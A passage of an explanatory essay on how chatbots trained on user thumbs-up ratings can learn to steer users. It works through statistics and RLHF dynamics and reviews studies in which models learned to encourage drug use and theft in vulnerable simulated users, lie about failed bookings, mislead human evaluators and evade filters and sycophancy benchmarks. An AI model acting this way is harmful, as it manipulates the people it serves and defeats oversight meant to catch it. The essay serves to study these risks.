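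Training a chatbot in rounds is less precise than this, because one update affects many kinds of prompts at once and the penalty for moving away from the starting policy limits how much the model can change. The bound shows only that the number of ratings need not be the limiting factor.

### What one bit costs

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down reduces a user's degree of satisfaction to yes or no. Losing that detail might at least slow an optimizer that is learning to steer users.

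Hanna, Yang and Fragouli (2021), in *Solving Multi-Arm Bandit Using a Few Bits of Communication*, studied the effect of coarse feedback for a different reason. They were interested in small drones and wearable sensors that are too limited to transmit precise measurements. In their simplest scheme, a sensor measures a reward between 0 and 1 and uses it as the probability of sending a 1 rather than a 0. A reward of 0.7, for example, produces a 1 with probability 0.7. A single message is imprecise, but the average of many messages approaches the average reward.

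If rewards vary across most of their possible range, the loss from using binary ratings is small, and the guarantee on regret worsens by no more than a constant factor. If rewards cluster tightly within a wide range, the guarantee worsens in proportion to the range divided by the spread. In general, the type of scheme the researchers studied needs at least 2.2 bits per reward to stay within 1.5 times the regret achieved with exact rewards, and the one they built needs 3.4 on average.

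Suppose users could report satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1, and two strategies average 0.60 and 0.65. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, telling the strategies apart would take about 1,000 exact scores per strategy, compared with 1,470 binary ratings. If the standard deviation is only 0.1, it would take 63 exact scores per strategy, or 23 times as many binary ratings.

Real users probably click thumbs-up when their satisfaction with an answer exceeds some personal threshold, rather than at random. In that case, the thumbs-up rate no longer tracks average satisfaction. If everyone's threshold is 0.5, an answer that leaves every user at 0.55 gets 100% approval, while an answer that leaves 80% of users at 0.9 and the rest at 0.4 gets 80%, even though its average satisfaction is 0.8.

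Lau and Scarlett (2025), in *Quantile Multi-Armed Bandits with 1-bit Feedback*, analyzed a learner that gets only yes-or-no answers. It looks for the option with the highest median reward, or another chosen quantile, and after each trial it can ask one question of the form "was the reward at most 0.6?" It narrows down the quantile by raising or lowering the threshold after each batch of answers, much as someone can find a number between 1 and 100 in seven yes-or-no questions. The number of trials it needs is close to the minimum for a learner that sees exact rewards, and grows only with the logarithm of the range of possible rewards.

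This result requires that the learner can move the threshold, which a thumbs button doesn't allow. Each user privately decides what earns a thumbs up, and the developer can't adjust that standard. Lau and Scarlett also assume that each option's rewards come from a distribution that never changes.

These losses matter if a developer wants to know how satisfied people are, but they don't affect an optimizer trained to raise the thumbs-up rate, because the rating is its entire reward. The figure of 79 ratings to tell 60% from 80% already accounts for the ratings being binary. Binary ratings therefore make it harder to learn how to serve people well, but do little to prevent an optimizer from learning whatever gets people to click thumbs-up.

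### Raters who follow the crowd or misjudge

All the counts so far assume that each rating honestly reports the user's own reaction. Tang and Ho (2019), in *Bandit Learning with Biased Human Feedback*, studied what happens when people see earlier ratings and let those influence their own, as they may on YouTube or Quora. In their model, each item has a fixed quality, defined as the chance that a user has a good experience with it. The platform's goal is to maximize good experiences, but it observes only the ratings.

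In the milder version, the chance of a positive rating depends on the item's quality and its average rating so far, for example as a weighted mix of the two. The average still settles at a value that lets the platform work out the quality, provided it knows how strongly users follow the crowd. Tang and Ho give an algorithm whose regret per user shrinks towards zero. Learning slows down noticeably only when users give the crowd more weight than their own experience.

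In the harsher version, the crowd's influence also grows with the number of earlier ratings. The chance of a positive rating is (*m* × quality + number of earlier positive ratings) ÷ (*m* + number of earlier ratings), where *m* is the weight people give to their own experience. The average settles at a random value that depends on the luck of the early ratings. If *m* = 10 and two items have qualities of 60% and 80%, the worse item ends up with the higher average permanently in about 15% of cases. Tang and Ho prove that even an infinite number of ratings contains only a limited amount of information about quality, so no algorithm can reliably find the better item.

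Their remedy is to hide the earlier ratings from a small share of users, such as the first thousand out of a million, assuming those people will rate honestly. Chatbots mostly do this already, since users normally don't see how others rated an answer. This obstacle therefore does little to slow a model that learns from private thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

People can also misjudge what they want when no crowd influences them. In *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied users who choose between two options but perceive the difference in value with some error. The error can be adversarial, but its maximum size shrinks as users gain experience. At round *t* it is at most a constant times *t*^(ρ − 1), where ρ is between 0 and 1. After 10,000 rounds, the largest possible error is 1% of its initial size if ρ = 0.5 and 10% if ρ = 0.75.

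Researchers proved that regret over *T* rounds must grow at least in proportion to the larger of √*T* and *T*^ρ, and they gave an algorithm that nearly achieves this. Ignoring constants, the bound for a million rounds is about 1,000 when ρ = 0.5 and about 32,000 when ρ = 0.75. The bound suggests that shrinking errors may be no easier to handle than errors an adversary can place at will, although the researchers had hoped they would be.

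At ρ = 1 the errors may not shrink, and regret can grow as fast as the number of rounds, so there is effectively no guarantee. Steering may well be such a case. If flattery makes an answer seem better than it is, and people don't learn to discount it, more rounds won't correct the mistake.

Cheng and colleagues let users' perception improve over time, but the values they perceive stay fixed. The other results make similar assumptions. Tang and Ho's items never change in quality, and Kaufmann and colleagues' paper on A/B testing sets aside "possible long-term effects on users". These assumptions may be a fair approximation for flattery, which relies on a wish that users already have. But an answer that persuades someone to feel certain can change how that person rates the next answer, and the 80% that the learner is trying to estimate may then depend on its earlier answers.

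## Why a pretrained model needs fewer ratings

The counts so far are for a learner that starts with a list of strategies and no knowledge of which ones work. A chatbot starts much further along, because before any user rates its answers, its developer has trained it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large amount of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model that can already write careful advice, flattery and sales talk, so the ratings only have to change how often it writes each.

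### What one rating can reveal

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down therefore carries at most one bit. It usually carries far less information about which strategy works, because users who see the same strategy still rate it differently.

Suppose the model picks at random between the candid answer about the job, which has 60% approval, and the answer that pushes for certainty, which has 80%. For someone who sees only the rating, a thumbs-up moves the odds of which answer the user got from even to 4:3 in favor of certainty, and a thumbs-down moves them to 2:1 in favor of candor. On average, the rating gives 0.035 bits of information about which answer it was. If the choice is between candor and flattery, at 60% and 65%, it gives only 0.0019 bits.

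Suppose the model has 100 strategies, of which 99 earn 60% approval and one earns 80%. Identifying the best one takes log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits. At 0.035 bits per rating, the learner needs at least about 190 ratings. If it has to test every strategy separately, the earlier formula gives about 29 ratings to rule out each one with a 5% chance of error, or about 2,900 in all. Both figures are rough. A real learner may need far more than 190 ratings, and the 2,900 leaves out the extra ratings needed to keep 99 separate 5% risks from adding up.

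The two figures differ because they are based on different assumptions about how many strategies each answer uses. If each answer uses only one of the 100 strategies, most ratings concern a strategy that makes no difference, and the first rating provides about 0.0013 bits. The optimizer can get 0.035 bits from every rating only if each answer uses about half of the remaining candidate strategies at once.

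Mathematicians call this group testing. Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019), in *Group Testing*, trace it to the 1940s, when the US Army was screening recruits for syphilis. Robert Dorfman proposed testing mixed blood from many recruits at once, since a negative result clears everyone in the pool. If exactly one of 100 recruits is infected, testing them one at a time can take 99 tests, while repeatedly halving the group takes at most seven. No method can guarantee fewer, because six yes-or-no results can distinguish only 64 cases.

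A chatbot's answer resembles one of Dorfman's pools because it combines many traits. It may be short, warm, confident and full of examples, and a thumbs-up is weak evidence about each of these. Over thousands of rated answers with different mixtures of traits, the optimizer can learn which traits earn approval. The figure of 190 assumes ideal mixtures, traits that don't interact and a learner that uses all the information in each rating, so real training needs more ratings.

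Written feedback could carry much more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) gives an upper limit of 3.3 bits for a score from 1 to 10 and about 17,600 bits for 1,024 tokens of text, though much of the text's capacity is used to encode word choice.

### Few bits, large changes

Researchers disagree about how much a large model can learn from so little information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) makes the pessimistic case. Each token can supply up to 16 bits early in pretraining and about 3 bits later. Reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail task supplies at most one bit per episode (one complete attempt at the task), reaching that maximum only if the model succeeds about half the time. An episode can run from thousands of tokens to more than a million. The essay concludes that reinforcement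 learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information than pretraining for the same amount of computing.

Chatbot ratings also provide little information per generated token. If answers average 300 tokens and users rate one answer in a thousand, the developer gets at most one bit for every 300,000 tokens. But collecting the ratings costs the developer little, because it has to generate those tokens for its users anyway.

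Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* makes a similar calculation and finds that training still works well. It tests low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The training used about 10,000 math problems with 32 attempts at each, which provides at most 320,000 bits. The smallest possible LoRA for the 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million trainable numbers, more than enough to store those bits. Training this LoRA worked as well as training the whole model.

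Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, training only 13 numbers (26 bytes) in a model with 7.6 billion. With reinforcement learning, accuracy on grade-school math problems rose from 76% to 91%. Supervised training, in which the model imitates written solutions, reached 83% with the same 13 numbers. The size of the gain on this test is uncertain, because another table in the paper lists the model's accuracy before this training as 88%. The average score across six math tests is more convincing. It rose from 40% to 50% with 13 numbers trained, and to 55% with the entire model trained.

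They attribute this to the reward, which helps separate useful features from irrelevant ones. Features that contribute to a right answer keep appearing with rewards, while accidental features of the wording appear both with and without them, so their effects cancel out. A model that imitates a written solution gets no reward to separate the two, so it has to learn the phrasing along with the reasoning.

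This partly settles the disagreement. Pretraining supplies far more bits, but they help the model predict everything people write, whereas the few bits in a reward all concern the behavior the developer is rewarding. Those few bits are enough if the base model is already close to that behavior. Specifying one particular 300-token answer from scratch would take about 4,800 bits, at 16 bits per token, although many other wordings would work as well. If the base model already follows the right strategy in 1% of its answers, selecting that strategy takes only 6.6 bits.

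The 26 bytes measure the size of the change to the model, and finding that change took much more feedback. Morris and colleagues used 90,000 rewards, from three passes through 7,500 problems with four attempts at each. Math answers can also be graded consistently, while two users can rate the same advice differently. The result suggests that the change to a model can be tiny, but it does not mean that a few hundred user ratings would retrain a chatbot. Morris and colleagues also found that larger models needed smaller updates to get most of the benefit.

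The feedback can also be very narrow. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), a model trained repeatedly on a single math problem scored 73.6% on a standard test, the same as a model trained on 1,200 problems including that one. One problem can't teach much mathematics, so the training must mostly have brought out abilities the model already had.

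The Oxford essay suggests that reinforcement learning teaches a model a lot in the areas it rewards but adds little elsewhere. That would be a drawback for a company hoping for general intelligence, but it offers little protection against steering, because a chatbot trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is rewarded for approval.

### Selection, one round at a time

The simplest way to train on ratings is to keep the answers that got a thumbs-up and train the next version of the model to imitate them. Suppose the model pushes people towards certainty in 1% of its answers to the job question and is candid in the rest. Of 10,000 rated answers, 100 push for certainty, and 80 of those get a thumbs-up. Of the 9,900 candid answers, 5,940 get one. Answers that push for certainty therefore make up 80 of the 6,020 approved answers, or 1.33%, and the next version gives them at that rate.

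Each round multiplies the odds of certainty by 80/60:

| Rounds of training | Share of answers that push for certainty |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 4 | 3% |
| 8 | 9% |
| 12 | 24% |
| 16 | 50% |
| 20 | 76% |
| 24 | 91% |

Someone reading a sample of answers might notice nothing for the first few rounds. A strategy that starts at one answer in 10,000 takes about 32 rounds to reach half of all answers, and one that starts at one in a million takes 48, so being 100 times rarer adds only 16 rounds. A smaller approval gap slows the spread more. Flattery, with 65% approval, would need about 57 rounds to go from 1% to 50% of answers against candor.

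The table assumes that each version reproduces the approved answers in exactly the right proportions and that every round has enough ratings for random variation to average out. With 1,000 ratings per round, a one-in-a-million strategy would almost certainly not appear.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies the same process in image generators. Midjourney offers four pictures for each prompt, users pick a favorite, and the favorites can end up in the training data of later models. The paper proves that if users choose from a very large number of candidates, each round multiplies an image's probability by e^(reward), times a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. With fewer candidates the change is smaller, and choosing among four can't multiply a probability by more than four.

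Standard RLHF reaches a similar result in one step. It looks for the policy that maximizes average reward minus a penalty coefficient times the KL divergence from the starting model. The solution is the reweighting formula that Shapira and colleagues used, with the factor e^(β × reward) written as e^(reward ÷ penalty coefficient).

Moving a little probability from candor to certainty raises approval by 0.20 per unit moved. It also increases the divergence from the starting model, and the amount subtracted for divergence per unit moved grows as certainty becomes more common than it was in that model. The best policy is the point where this amount equals the gain in approval. There, the odds of certainty are e^(0.20 ÷ penalty) times their starting value. With a penalty of 0.1, the factor is 7.4 and certainty goes from 1% of answers to 7%. With a penalty of 0.05 it reaches 36%, and with 0.02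 more than 99%.

Ferbach and colleagues show that *t* rounds of picking favorites have the same effect as RLHF with a penalty of 1/*t* for moving away from the original model. Keeping only answers with a thumbs-up also has this effect, if the reward is the logarithm of the approval rate. Many mild rounds are therefore equivalent to one aggressive round. A developer who measures the penalty from the latest version rather than the original model has the same problem, because ten rounds with a penalty of 1 move the model as far as one round with a penalty of 0.1.

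Some training methods give extra weight to rare successes. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, generates several answers to each prompt and scores each answer by how many standard deviations its reward is from the group's average. If 1% of answers succeed, a success gets a weight of about 10 and a failure about 0.1. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) proved that in an idealized version of GRPO with binary rewards, the success rate settles above the starting model's over repeated rounds, under mild assumptions. But the proof requires a starting rate above zero.

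### What the base model never writes

Selection can't raise a strategy's probability from zero, so much depends on coverage, which is how much probability a base model gives to the answers that training would favor.

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) measures how well the base model already covers good answers. It divides an answer's probability under the best KL-penalized policy by its probability under the base model, and takes the largest value over all prompts and answers. If the best policy would use a strategy half the time and the base model uses it 1% of the time, the ratio is 50. If the base model uses it once in a million answers, the ratio is 500,000. The ratio is roughly the number of answers someone would have to sample from the base model before a good one turned up by chance.

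Methods that learn only from the answers the model happens to give can need at least about that many ratings. The penalty limits this number because it limits how far the best policy can move. With a penalty of 0.1, a strategy with a 20-point advantage over its rivals becomes at most 7.4 times as likely. A strategy that starts with a probability of one in a million therefore stays very rare.

Other methods explore actively by seeking out unusual answers that would be informative to rate. Foster and colleagues show that, in a simplified model, the number of ratings these methods need doesn't depend on coverage. The amount of computing still does, because any method that draws answers from the base model has to draw many before it finds a very rare one. Active exploration can therefore reduce the number of ratings needed, but it can't make up for a base model that almost never produces the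 strategy.

A company that trains on thumbs from ordinary use is mostly learning passively, so poor coverage would slow it down a great deal.

For common kinds of steering, though, coverage is probably good. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for the success of best-of-N, which draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. It also proves that learning to predict the next token tends to produce good coverage of whatever the training text contains, even when the model's predictions are still mediocre by the usual measure. Internet text includes advertisements, horoscopes, fan letters and advice columns that tell readers what they want to hear, so a model trained on it has very likely learned to write such things.

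In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) tested how much the starting repertoire matters. They gave a small model arithmetic puzzles in which invented symbols stood for numbers. In some puzzles the model had to find the result of a series of steps, and in others it was given the result and had to find the starting number. It could work forwards from the start or backwards from the end, and each method suited one kind of puzzle. They trained one version of the model on forward solutions, a second on backward solutions and a third on a mixture. All three got about 80% of the easier puzzles right.

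Each version was then trained on harder puzzles, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The version that knew both methods soon reached at least 95% accuracy. The forward-only version stalled at about 60% and the backward-only version at about 50%, and neither discovered the method it was missing. The version that knew both had at first chosen between them at random, and most of its improvement came from learning which method to use on which puzzle.

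Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning can create something new. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, reviews evidence on both sides. In some studies, a base model given enough attempts solves many of the same problems as the trained one, which suggests that training only made existing solutions more frequent. In others, models that had learned two operations separately learned to combine them through reinforcement learning. Qu argues that the outcome depends on where the model starts. In experiments with three small models, some reliably carried out every individual step but failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution for training to reward. A modest number of worked examples of the combination was enough to start the learning. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) checked for 60 basic skills in models that carry out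 tasks on a computer. Reinforcement learning added few new skills and mainly changed how the models selected and combined those they had.

An elaborate form of steering could face the same obstacle as Qu's models. Suppose it combines flattery, one-sided examples and a confident verdict, and each appears independently in 1% of answers. All three then appear together in one answer in a million. If only the full combination increased approval, passive training would almost never include an example of it. But each part may well increase approval by itself. If training raises the frequency of each part to 50%, the combination appears in one answer out of eight, even though people had rated almost no examples of it at the start.

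### Spreading ratings across prompts

Users ask many kinds of question besides whether to quit their jobs. If a developer had to collect 79 ratings of each of two strategies for every kind of question, 10,000 kinds would take about 1.6 million ratings. If certainty had the same effect on approval for every kind, 158 ratings would be enough for all of them. The number needed is somewhere in between, and training a reward model is a way to find out how well ratings on one kind of question predict ratings on another.

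A reward model converts a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers, called features, and combines them into a predicted rating. Because it starts from a pretrained language model, it already represents a confident tone or a compliment in much the same way whether the subject is a job, a divorce or a house purchase. Training on a thumbs-up for a confident answer about a job therefore slightly raises the predicted rating of confident answers about divorce, even if nobody has rated one.

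In Foster and colleagues' simplified model, if the reward is a weighted sum of *d* features, the best active methods need on the order of *d*²/ε² ratings to get within ε of the best possible policy. For 30 features and an ε of 5 percentage points, that is 360,000 ratings, ignoring constant factors. The formula doesn't include the number of possible prompts and answers.

Training without a reward model has a similar effect, since the same weights produce all of a chatbot's answers. An update that makes the model more confident about jobs is likely to make it more confident about other topics too. In Morris and colleagues' experiment, the same 13 numbers applied to every problem.

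This sharing also produces mistakes. Suppose three-quarters of the rated questions are factual and the rest are personal, and that a confident answer raises approval by 30 points on factual questions but lowers it by 10 on personal ones. A reward model that doesn't distinguish between the two will add the average, 20 points, for confidence on both, so it favors confident answers even to personal questions, where they lower approval. The model can also attribute approval to the wrong trait. If confident answers in the data tend to be longer, it may be impossible to tell from the ratings whether users liked the confidence or the length.

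Optimization then favors answers that the reward model overrates. If 100 candidate answers would each earn 60% approval in reality, and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest-scoring answer will have a predicted approval of about 72%, only because the model overrates it most. Ferbach and colleagues saw a related effect in a small experiment, where repeated retraining on pictures chosen by a reward model amplified that model's biases.

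Fresh ratings can correct such errors. After the new version is released, users approve of its overrated answers 60% of the time instead of 72%, and the next reward model can learn from the difference. Fresh ratings would not correct the certainty strategy, because users actually approve of it 80% of the time. Better reward models and more ratings would therefore remove the accidental errors but not this kind of steering.

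## How a model learns which users reward steering

Suppose the answer that pushes for certainty works on only 2% of users, raising their approval from 60% to 80%. Everyone else notices the pressure, and their approval falls from 60% to 40%. If a model gives this answer to everybody, average approval drops by about 19 points, so training would soon make the answer rarer.

If the model gives the answer only to the 2%, average approval rises by 0.4 points instead. To learn this, the optimizer has to compare the two answers among those users. At 79 ratings per answer, it needs 158 ratings from the 2%, which means collecting about 8,000 ratings from all users. If users rate one response in a thousand, the model has to give about 8 million responses to collect that many.

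A developer who watches only average approval needs far more data to notice the effect. Everyone else's ratings stay the same and dilute the improvement, so telling 60% from 60.4% takes about 235,000 ratings of each version of the model. A model could therefore learn to steer a small minority long before the developer could detect the change in average approval.

The figure of 8,000 ratings assumes that the groups of users to compare are known in advance, but the optimizer has to discover what sets them apart. Suppose there are 1,000 possible clues, such as a hobby or a turn of phrase, that each apply to 2% of users, and only one of them matters. Keeping the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% then takes about three times as many ratings, or 24,000. With a million possible clues, it takes about 40,000. A neural network doesn't test clues one at a time, but the calculation shows why the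 search can take relatively few ratings, because every rating counts towards all the comparisons at once.

### How sure the model has to be

Real clues are imperfect. If steering gains as much approval from a user in the 2% group as it loses from a user outside it, it raises expected approval only when the user is more likely than not to be in the group. A random user's odds of being in the group are 1 to 49, so a clue has to be more than 49 times as common in the group as outside it. If 90% of the group and 1% of other users say that they always follow expert advice, the odds for someone who says so are 90 to 49, and steering raises expected approval. If 3% of other users say it too, the odds are 30 to 49, and steering lowers expected approval.

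Several weak clues can replace a strong one. If five independent clues are each 2.2 times as common in the group, the combination of all five is about 52 times as common there. Weaker evidence is also enough when steering users outside the group lowers their approval only slightly. If their approval falls by only 2 points, the clues need to be only five times as common in the group.

A user's own ratings are a slow way to find out whether they reward steering. Someone in the 2% approves of the certainty answer 80% of the time and anyone else 40% of the time, so each thumbs-up for it doubles the odds that the user is in the 2%. It would take six in a row to raise the probability above 50%, and few people rate that often. Most of the evidence about a particular user therefore has to come from what they write.

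### A minority among simulated users

In 2024, Williams and colleagues tested whether training would find such a minority without anyone pointing it out. They call users gameable if a model can get good ratings from them by harmful means.

The experiments included two other settings besides the therapy chats and the advice to undecided users. In one, a chatbot tried to book flights, hotels, restaurants or events with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the error message. In the other, users with liberal, conservative, socialist or alt-right views asked political questions.

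The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Other language models played the users and scored its answers from 1 to 10. In each round of KTO, the researchers labeled the highest-scoring sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the lowest-scoring sixteenth thumbs-down. They repeated this until the scores stopped rising.

The amount of data was modest. The researchers list 160 new conversations per environment in each round, which yield ten good examples and ten bad ones. They wrote 3,200 opening situations for each of 28 scenarios, such as gambling or hotel reservations, and never reused one within a run. If the 160 conversations are per scenario, a run could last at most 20 rounds and use 400 labeled conversations per scenario.

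When every user was gameable, the harmful behavior grew more extreme during training. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use, violence and theft. It told a pharmacist with a gambling addiction that taking medication from work to sell was a clever plan, and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice. The booking chatbot claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, ignored the failure, or suggested that the user might not want to go after all. The political chatbot agreed with even the most extreme views.

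The researchers then made only some of the therapy users gameable. In the overspending scenario, for example, they told the model playing a gameable user that this person wanted the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. When the model played any other user, they told it that the person wanted to be told not to overspend. The chatbot also received background notes that described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

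Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users in harmful behavior while treating the other 98% appropriately. The share of gameable users made almost no difference to how harmfully the chatbot treated them.

In one comparison, a model trained with 10% gameable users changed its advice sharply depending on how the notes described the user. A restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days could barely stay awake at work, and asked whether a small dose would get him through the week. The model urged him to take the drug when the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, but suggested exercise or meditation when they described him as willing to examine what his addiction had done to his family.

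Williams and colleagues argue that learning depends on the number of gameable examples rather than their share of the data. They point out that a language model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up less than 5% of its training data. In the invented case, the optimizer likewise needs 158 ratings from the group whatever the group's size, so if the group were one user in 1,300, it would need about 205,000 ratings in total.

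The experiment is weaker evidence of how many thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from real users such learning would take, because its labels were much less noisy than real clicks. The simulated rater's score was an average of all ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the rating model assigned to each, which removed most of the randomness in a single rating. Only conversations with scores at one extreme or the other then received a label. The researchers chose this method because language models were bad at imitating users who rarely click.

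They also repeated the four experiments, with all users gameable, on Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. Harmful behavior rose there as well, even though the researchers had tuned the training less. All of these models are small by 2026 standards. A more capable model should be better at picking up clues about its users, but its safety training may also be harder to undo, and the 2024 results can't show which effect is larger.

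### Are the hints and the users realistic?

An obvious objection is that the notes gave the game away by calling gameable users gullible. Williams and colleagues therefore ran four more versions, with half the users gameable:

| What set gameable users apart | What happened |
|---|---|
| Notes that mentioned a liking for red rather than blue | The model learned harmful behavior faster than with the notes on gullibility |
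| Clear differences in the user's first message, with no notes | The model again learned faster |
| Subtle differences in the first message, with no notes | The model struggled after one message but not after two |
| Nothing at the start of the conversation | Harmful behavior in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others |

The result with colors suggests that the model's learning didn't depend on the word "gullible". The researchers think the word may even have slowed learning by making the model more careful with those users at first. A liking for red has nothing to do with wanting encouragement to gamble, but the ratings linked the two, and the model learned that link during training.

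The last row is weaker evidence about small minorities. Harmful behavior was 3.75 times as common with gameable users as with others, so the model had learned something about who they were. When half the users are gameable, even slight evidence that a user is gameable is enough for steering to raise the expected reward. In the invented case with 2%, the evidence would have to favor that conclusion by more than 49 to 1. The researchers expected the rates to change with the share of gameable users, and they tested the 2% minority only with notes that described each user's character.

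The other objection is that real people don't rate like these simulated users. The researchers largely concede this, since real booking tools usually work and harmful choices don't reliably lead to good experiences. But they reply that training needs only a small minority who rate this way. They expect one to exist because some people reward agreement, some rate before the harm appears, many can't see what the software did behind the scenes, and a few may reward harmful answers on purpose. Testing this on real users would have meant repeatedly releasing a model that might harm them.

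That reply makes it plausible that such users exist, but their approval gap may be smaller than that of the simulated gameable users, who had explicit instructions to favor encouragement. If steering raised approval among 2% of real users from 60% to only 65%, the comparison would take about 147,000 ratings in total instead of 8,000. A large service could still collect that many, but a small one might not.

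### Why standard tests and filters fell short

It is hard to detect that a model treats certain users differently with tests that don't include those users. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. One sycophancy test adds a remark such as "I think the answer is" to a quiz question and checks whether the model's accuracy changes. The other asks for feedback on a poem, an argument or a math solution, with or without a comment that the user likes it or wrote it.

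Test scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. For the therapy model with 2% gameable users, the difference from the original model disappeared. The chatbot that advised undecided users became less sycophantic on the tests while its advice became more harmful. None of the test questions included a description of a dependent user, so they didn't trigger the learned behavior.

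A reader of Williams and colleagues' summary suggested rerunning the tests with each user's stored notes included. The researchers replied that this would be affordable and would probably catch some, but not all, of the harmful behavior.

Reading the model's reasoning did not help much either. When the researchers told the model to think in a private scratchpad before it answered, it nearly always justified harmful advice as being good for the user. A reviewer looking for an open plan to exploit the user would usually have found expressions of concern instead. In an extreme case, where thousands of doctors were certain that methamphetamine would kill the user, only one of 20 responses advised against taking it. The training had never involved a scratchpad, so it had distorted the model's reasoning without rewarding any reasoning directly.

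The researchers also tried two ways of preventing the behavior. The first was to mix in standard safety data, which were answers that people had judged harmless or harmful. Even when this data made up 75% of the training examples, it reduced the harm only slightly. But it improved scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, which made the model look safer than it was.

The second was to have GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. The researchers tried giving it a short instruction, a long list of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and in some versions they used the rejected conversations as bad examples. This often helped, but no version solved the problem, and the filtering failed in two ways.

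In the therapy and political settings, the judge flagged most of the harmful conversations, yet the model kept producing them. The conversations that passed the filter still differed in how far they went along with the user, and those that went slightly further got better ratings. The model extrapolated from that difference to behavior well beyond anything it had trained on. By the end, the judge rejected nearly all of the therapy conversations. Even if a filter removes every harmful example, the ratings of the remaining ones can still train the model toward harmful behavior.

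In the booking setting, the judge stopped the lies about successful bookings. The model then learned to talk users out of booking, which also let it avoid mentioning the error. For instance, when a user asked about a film festival and worried about the subtitles, the model suggested trying a shorter film before buying a pass. The judge let this through even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the errors and that hiding them counted as deception. Such steering can be hard to distinguish from honest advice, because the same suggestion could be sensible if the tool had worked.

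### When the model knows nothing about the rater

Companies also pay people to rate answers. The model usually has no information about these raters, so it can't adapt to one person's weaknesses and can learn only what works on raters in general.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied this case with real people. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write short programs. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two models' answers. For programming, they rewarded the model when its code passed the two easiest tests, which resembled how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

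The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. The readers had three minutes to judge an answer and the students had ten minutes to judge a program, and both earned more for being right. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
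|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose while the share of correct answers hardly changed. The reading model made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the three to five tests evaluators typically wrote for it. The evaluators still made an effort, since those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work than on the original's.

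A serious problem with the reading results weakens what looks like strong evidence that training on approval teaches a model to mislead people. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reviews the code. Carroll had also co-led the study that used simulated users.

They found that the reward model never saw the passage that the question was about, so it had no way to reward correct answers. The model being trained saw only the first 482 tokens of passages that averaged about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, that was too little to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases, so the model could usually do little except guess and argue well for its guess.

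Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model. They gave both models the full text, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and asked for the reasoning before the answer. This time accuracy rose along with the reward, reaching more than 70%, and the misleading pattern disappeared.

But the missing text may not fully explain the original result. When Chandna and colleagues cut the passages again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore also depended on the older model or the way it was prompted. The team reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

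In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues defended the design by arguing that shortened inputs are common in training and that a busy person can't check every answer against a long document either. But the original paper had described its method as standard and had not mentioned these limits. The reading results are better understood as showing what happens when the source of reward can't check the facts. That situation is a fair model of a user who asks a chatbot about a document they haven't read, though a poor model of careful training.

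The programming results are better supported. The system cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on length may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also don't dispute that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to compete for whole audiences of simulated customers, voters and social media users, who chose between rival messages. The models had instructions to stay truthful. A 6.3% gain in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation. A 7.5% rise in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, although a relative increase of that size can start from a low level.

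A model doesn't need to identify anyone if it uses the same strategy on every user, but it gains only if the strategy works on more people than it puts off. In the invented case from the start of this section, using the strategy on everyone would lose 19 points. A model that knows who the user is can also gain from strategies that put off more people than they win over.

### What Likes reveal about a person

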